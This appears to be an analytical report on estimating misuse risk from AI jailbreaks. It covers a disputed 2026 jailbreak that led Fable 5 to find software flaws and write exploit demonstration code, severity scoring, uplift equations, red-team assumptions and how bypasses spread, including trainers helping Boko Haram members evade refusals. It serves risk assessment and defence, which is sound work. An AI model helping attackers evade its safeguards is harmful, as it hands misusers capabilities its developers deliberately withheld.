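The successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge took about 50 hours each, close to the "several days" of OC1. But hiring someone for 50 hours at $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic calculated for its early bounty, would cost $26,000, far more than an OC2 operation could spend. A talented amateur might find a universal jailbreak that a typical professional criminal couldn't afford to commission. These figures come from early classifiers, and cheaper labour may be available, but they show why an attacker's budget is a poor guide to bypass skill.

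If one member of a group can bypass safeguards and another can run a laboratory, the group has both skills even though neither person does. An analyst who gives every person or group a single tier is assuming that the skills go together.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak showed how little agreement there was on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

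The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Because the method came from corporate researchers, the argument was mainly about what other people could do with it.

CNAS said the information appeared useful for cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. When Anthropic tested weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, called it "the model working as intended" in an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted. She had read the report and said Anthropic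 was not paying her.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose them.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of this jailbreak, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. If weaker models gave the same help, someone who copied the method for misuse would have gained almost nothing. Officials may have worried that a minor bypass was a sign of worse ones to come, and testing only the reported method could not rule that out.

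### Scoring a jailbreak

The draft severity scale mentioned earlier, which Anthropic worked on with other companies, is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
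- Breadth: how many different attacks or targets the same method works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack, for someone who already has it.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated informational regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

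Discoverability is the part of the scale most closely related to the assumption about bypass skill. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero. The scale doesn't score the finder's intent, which matters only through what the finder does with the method.

This makes sense for a developer deciding how urgently to respond to a report, but it works less well for estimating total risk. A jailbreak that a criminal finds after months of work could also score zero for discoverability, even though someone who wants to misuse it already has it. Reviewers can raise the final level when they think the scores understate the danger, but only if they know about the criminal.

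In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for AI jailbreaks, modelled on the one for software flaws. It grades each jailbreak on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### From one jailbreak to a year's risk

A severity score ranks a single jailbreak. To estimate how much harm a model adds in a year, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" with these quantities:

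- N, the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that misusers are willing to spend.
- p(t), the chance of success after time t. It has three versions: p_none without the AI model, p_pre with an unprotected model, and p_post with a protected one.
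- Q, the number of harmful requests a misuser would make per week to an unprotected model.
- E(r), the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

In each case, the expected harm R is

R = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over the different lengths of time that misusers spend. The uplift is R_post − R_none, the harm with the protected model minus the harm without any model. Safeguards affect the result by adding time:

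p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With safeguards in place, a misuser who could make r requests to an unprotected model in r/Q weeks needs E(r) more weeks to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Without AI, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With AI, the chance is half a percentage point for each week of the model's help, so an unprotected model that helps for all 20 weeks gives a 10% chance. If getting past the safeguards takes 16 weeks, the misuser has four weeks of help and a 2% chance.

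| Case | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 100 | – |
| Unprotected model | 10% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Protected model | 2% | 200 | 100 |

Clymer and colleagues' equation for the case without AI uses p_pre, the success curve for an unprotected model, instead of p_none, which looks like a mistake. Since safeguards only add time, a protected model can't give a better chance of success than an unprotected one, so the printed equation could never produce a positive uplift. In the example it would give 200 − 1,000, or −800, which would mean that releasing the model saved 800 lives a year. Clymer and colleagues define p_none and describe the comparison correctly in words, so the method still works once p_none replaces p_pre.

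The corrected model can still give a negative uplift, because it assumes that misusers keep making the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. If the bypass took 19 weeks, a misuser would have one week of help and a 0.5% chance of success, which is worse than the 1% chance without AI. In practice, he would probably give up on the model and use other tools. A cautious estimator should therefore never let p_post fall below p_none.

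Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, because the developer would have little time to respond.

### The red team as a stand-in

The bypass times, E(r), come from a red team, so the model depends on the premise that red-teamers are more competent on average than novice misusers. To support this premise, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success and drop the weakest performers. The contractors would hold no shares in the company and know at least as much about the safeguards as a misuser could.

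These measures make the premise plausible, but a red team that is more competent than the misusers on average can still underestimate the risk. Continuing the example, suppose every red-teamer takes 25 weeks to get past the safeguards, while nine of the ten misusers take 30 weeks and the tenth takes one. The misusers average about 27 weeks, so the red team is more competent on average. No red-teamer succeeds within 20 weeks, so the estimated uplift is zero. But the tenth misuser has 19 weeks of help and a 9.5% chance of success, up from 1%, which adds 85 expected deaths a year.

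The developer needs the stronger premise that its best red-teamers are at least as fast as the best misusers. It could make the estimate more cautious by using only the times of its strongest testers, such as the government teams that have found many jailbreaks, rather than those of the whole red team.

The safety case also includes the claim that the AI model adds serious risk only by helping novices. A developer would rely on expert judgement to support it, and if the experts are wrong, the estimate leaves out the serious risk from helping attackers in the higher tiers.

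### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the tiers by modeling a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which an attacker must complete. Powerful attackers are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them.

In the model, if an attack happens, it probably comes from a powerful attacker, even though there are many more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds.

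An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak attackers, each with a 40% chance of completing any given step, and one strong attacker with a 90% chance. The last two rows of the table add a safeguard that 1% of the weak attackers can bypass by themselves and the strong attacker has a 90% chance of bypassing.

| Chain | Expected successes, weak attackers | Expected successes, strong attacker |
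|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Six steps | 4.1 | 0.53 |
| Six steps and a safeguard | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Six steps and a safeguard with a public bypass | 4.1 | 0.53 |

The safeguard cuts the risk from weak attackers by 99% because so few of them can bypass it. Here the assumption holds as developers hope, which leaves strong attackers as the main danger. A public bypass that works for everyone removes the entire reduction.

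Sandberg and Nelson give each attacker one level of power for the whole chain, so their model can't represent a hacker who easily gets past a classifier guard but then fails in the laboratory. Including such a hacker in a risk estimate requires a separate figure for bypass skill.

### Counting shared jailbreaks

Clymer and colleagues let the red team search for and buy other people's jailbreaks. That is realistic, but the resulting times mix access gained through skill with access gained through sharing. Separating the two is clearer.

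Let q be the share of misusers who can bypass the safeguards themselves, which is P(S | M) in the earlier notation. Let a be the chance that a misuser who can't do so gets a working bypass from somebody else, through any of the routes described earlier. The share of misusers with access is then

q + (1 − q)a

The values of q in this table are illustrative.

| Misusers with bypass skill, q | Access if a = 0 | Access if a = 10% | Access if a = 20% |
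|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 28% |

Without sharing, raising q from 1% to 10% multiplies access by ten. With sharing at a = 10%, the same change raises access from 10.9% to 19%, which is less than double. Even if no misuser had bypass skill, access would still be 10%.

Sharing gives more misusers access than skill does when (1 − q)a is greater than q, or equivalently when a is greater than q/(1 − q). If q is 1%, that happens when a is just over 1%. So if even two in every 100 unskilled misusers can get a bypass from others, how bypasses spread matters more than how many misusers can find them.

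The values of 10% and 20% match Anthropic's May 2025 forecast that effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or less. By February 2026 the company knew of none, so the true figure for public jailbreaks may have been close to zero. In that case q would matter a great deal. But the variable a also includes private sales, teaching and borrowed access. That February, one life sciences company alone could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and anyone who stole an exempt account would need no jailbreak.

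The share of days on which a public jailbreak works is also different from a person's chance of getting access. Suppose one works on 10% of days. A misuser who looks on one random day has a 10% chance of finding it working. If the working days are scattered at random, someone who checks daily for 30 days has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If they all fall in a single stretch of about 36 days a year, the chance is about 18%. An estimator who uses the forecast for a should therefore say how long misusers are likely to search and how long each jailbreak lasts.

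### Access that has to last

Brief access may be enough for fraud, but Anthropic expects a weapons project to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. For such projects, q and a should include only people who can keep their access that long.

Suppose a project takes eight weeks and each bypass works for two, so a misuser needs four in a row. A skilled misuser has an 80% chance of finding each one, and an unskilled misuser has a 10% chance of getting each one from somebody else. The skilled misuser has a 41% chance of keeping access throughout, and the unskilled misuser a 0.01% chance. If 1% of misusers are skilled, about 0.42% of all misusers keep access for the whole project, and nearly all of them are skilled. If 10% are skilled, about 4.1% do, almost ten times as many.

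The assumption therefore matters much more for long projects than for short ones if developers fix shared jailbreaks quickly and misusers can't easily replace them. But some misusers can get replacements from others. If 10% of unskilled misusers have a supplier who replaces every bypass that stops working, about 10.3% of all misusers keep access even when only 1% are skilled. The trainers who taught Boko Haram's members to get past refusals, and helped them when a model still refused, came close to being such suppliers. A patient misuser could also save up questions and ask them whenever a new public jailbreak appeared.

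### How to report the estimate

The claim that few misusers have bypass skill greatly affects a risk estimate only when two conditions hold. First, the model must give misusers help that they couldn't easily get elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model. Second, an unskilled misuser's chance of getting access from others for as long as the project needs it (a) must be small compared with the share of misusers who have the skill (q). If q is 1%, skilled misusers make up about 91% of those with access when a is 0.1%, but only about 9% when a is 10%.

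A single figure for "the chance that a misuser gets past the safeguards" hides all of this. An estimator should give a range for each tier and type of harm, and state the values of q and a used to calculate it. The table shows one way to do this, using invented values. For teams, q is the share with at least one member who can bypass the safeguards.

| Tier and harm | q | a | Share with access |
|---|---|---|---|
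| Individuals, a fraud that takes an afternoon | 0.5–5% | 1–20% | 1.5–24% |
| Individuals, a weapons project that takes weeks | 0.1–2% | 0.01–1% | 0.11–3.0% |
| Expert-backed teams, a weapons project that takes weeks | 10–60% | 5–30% | 14.5–72% |

Ranges like these also show which number is more worth measuring. For the fraud, starting from the low end, raising a to the top of its range increases access from 1.5% to 20.4%, while raising q to the top of its range increases it only to about 6%. For the individuals with a weapons project, q has the larger effect, since raising it increases access from 0.11% to 2.0%, while raising a increases it to 1.1%. A developer worried about fraud would therefore learn more by tracking how jailbreaks spread, while one worried about lone attackers with a weapons project would learn more by finding out how many misusers can get past its safeguards unaided.

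The estimator then has to multiply each share by the number of attempts in that tier. If 1,000 individuals and two expert teams attempted a weapons project, 30 individuals (3%) and between one and two teams (72%) would get access. The teams might still be the greater danger if each were far more likely to succeed.

The ranges should be wider for the stronger tiers. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about OC1 to OC3, and many said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. Combining the two high values and the two low values, as the table does, is also reasonable because weak safeguards would make jailbreaks easier both to find and to share.
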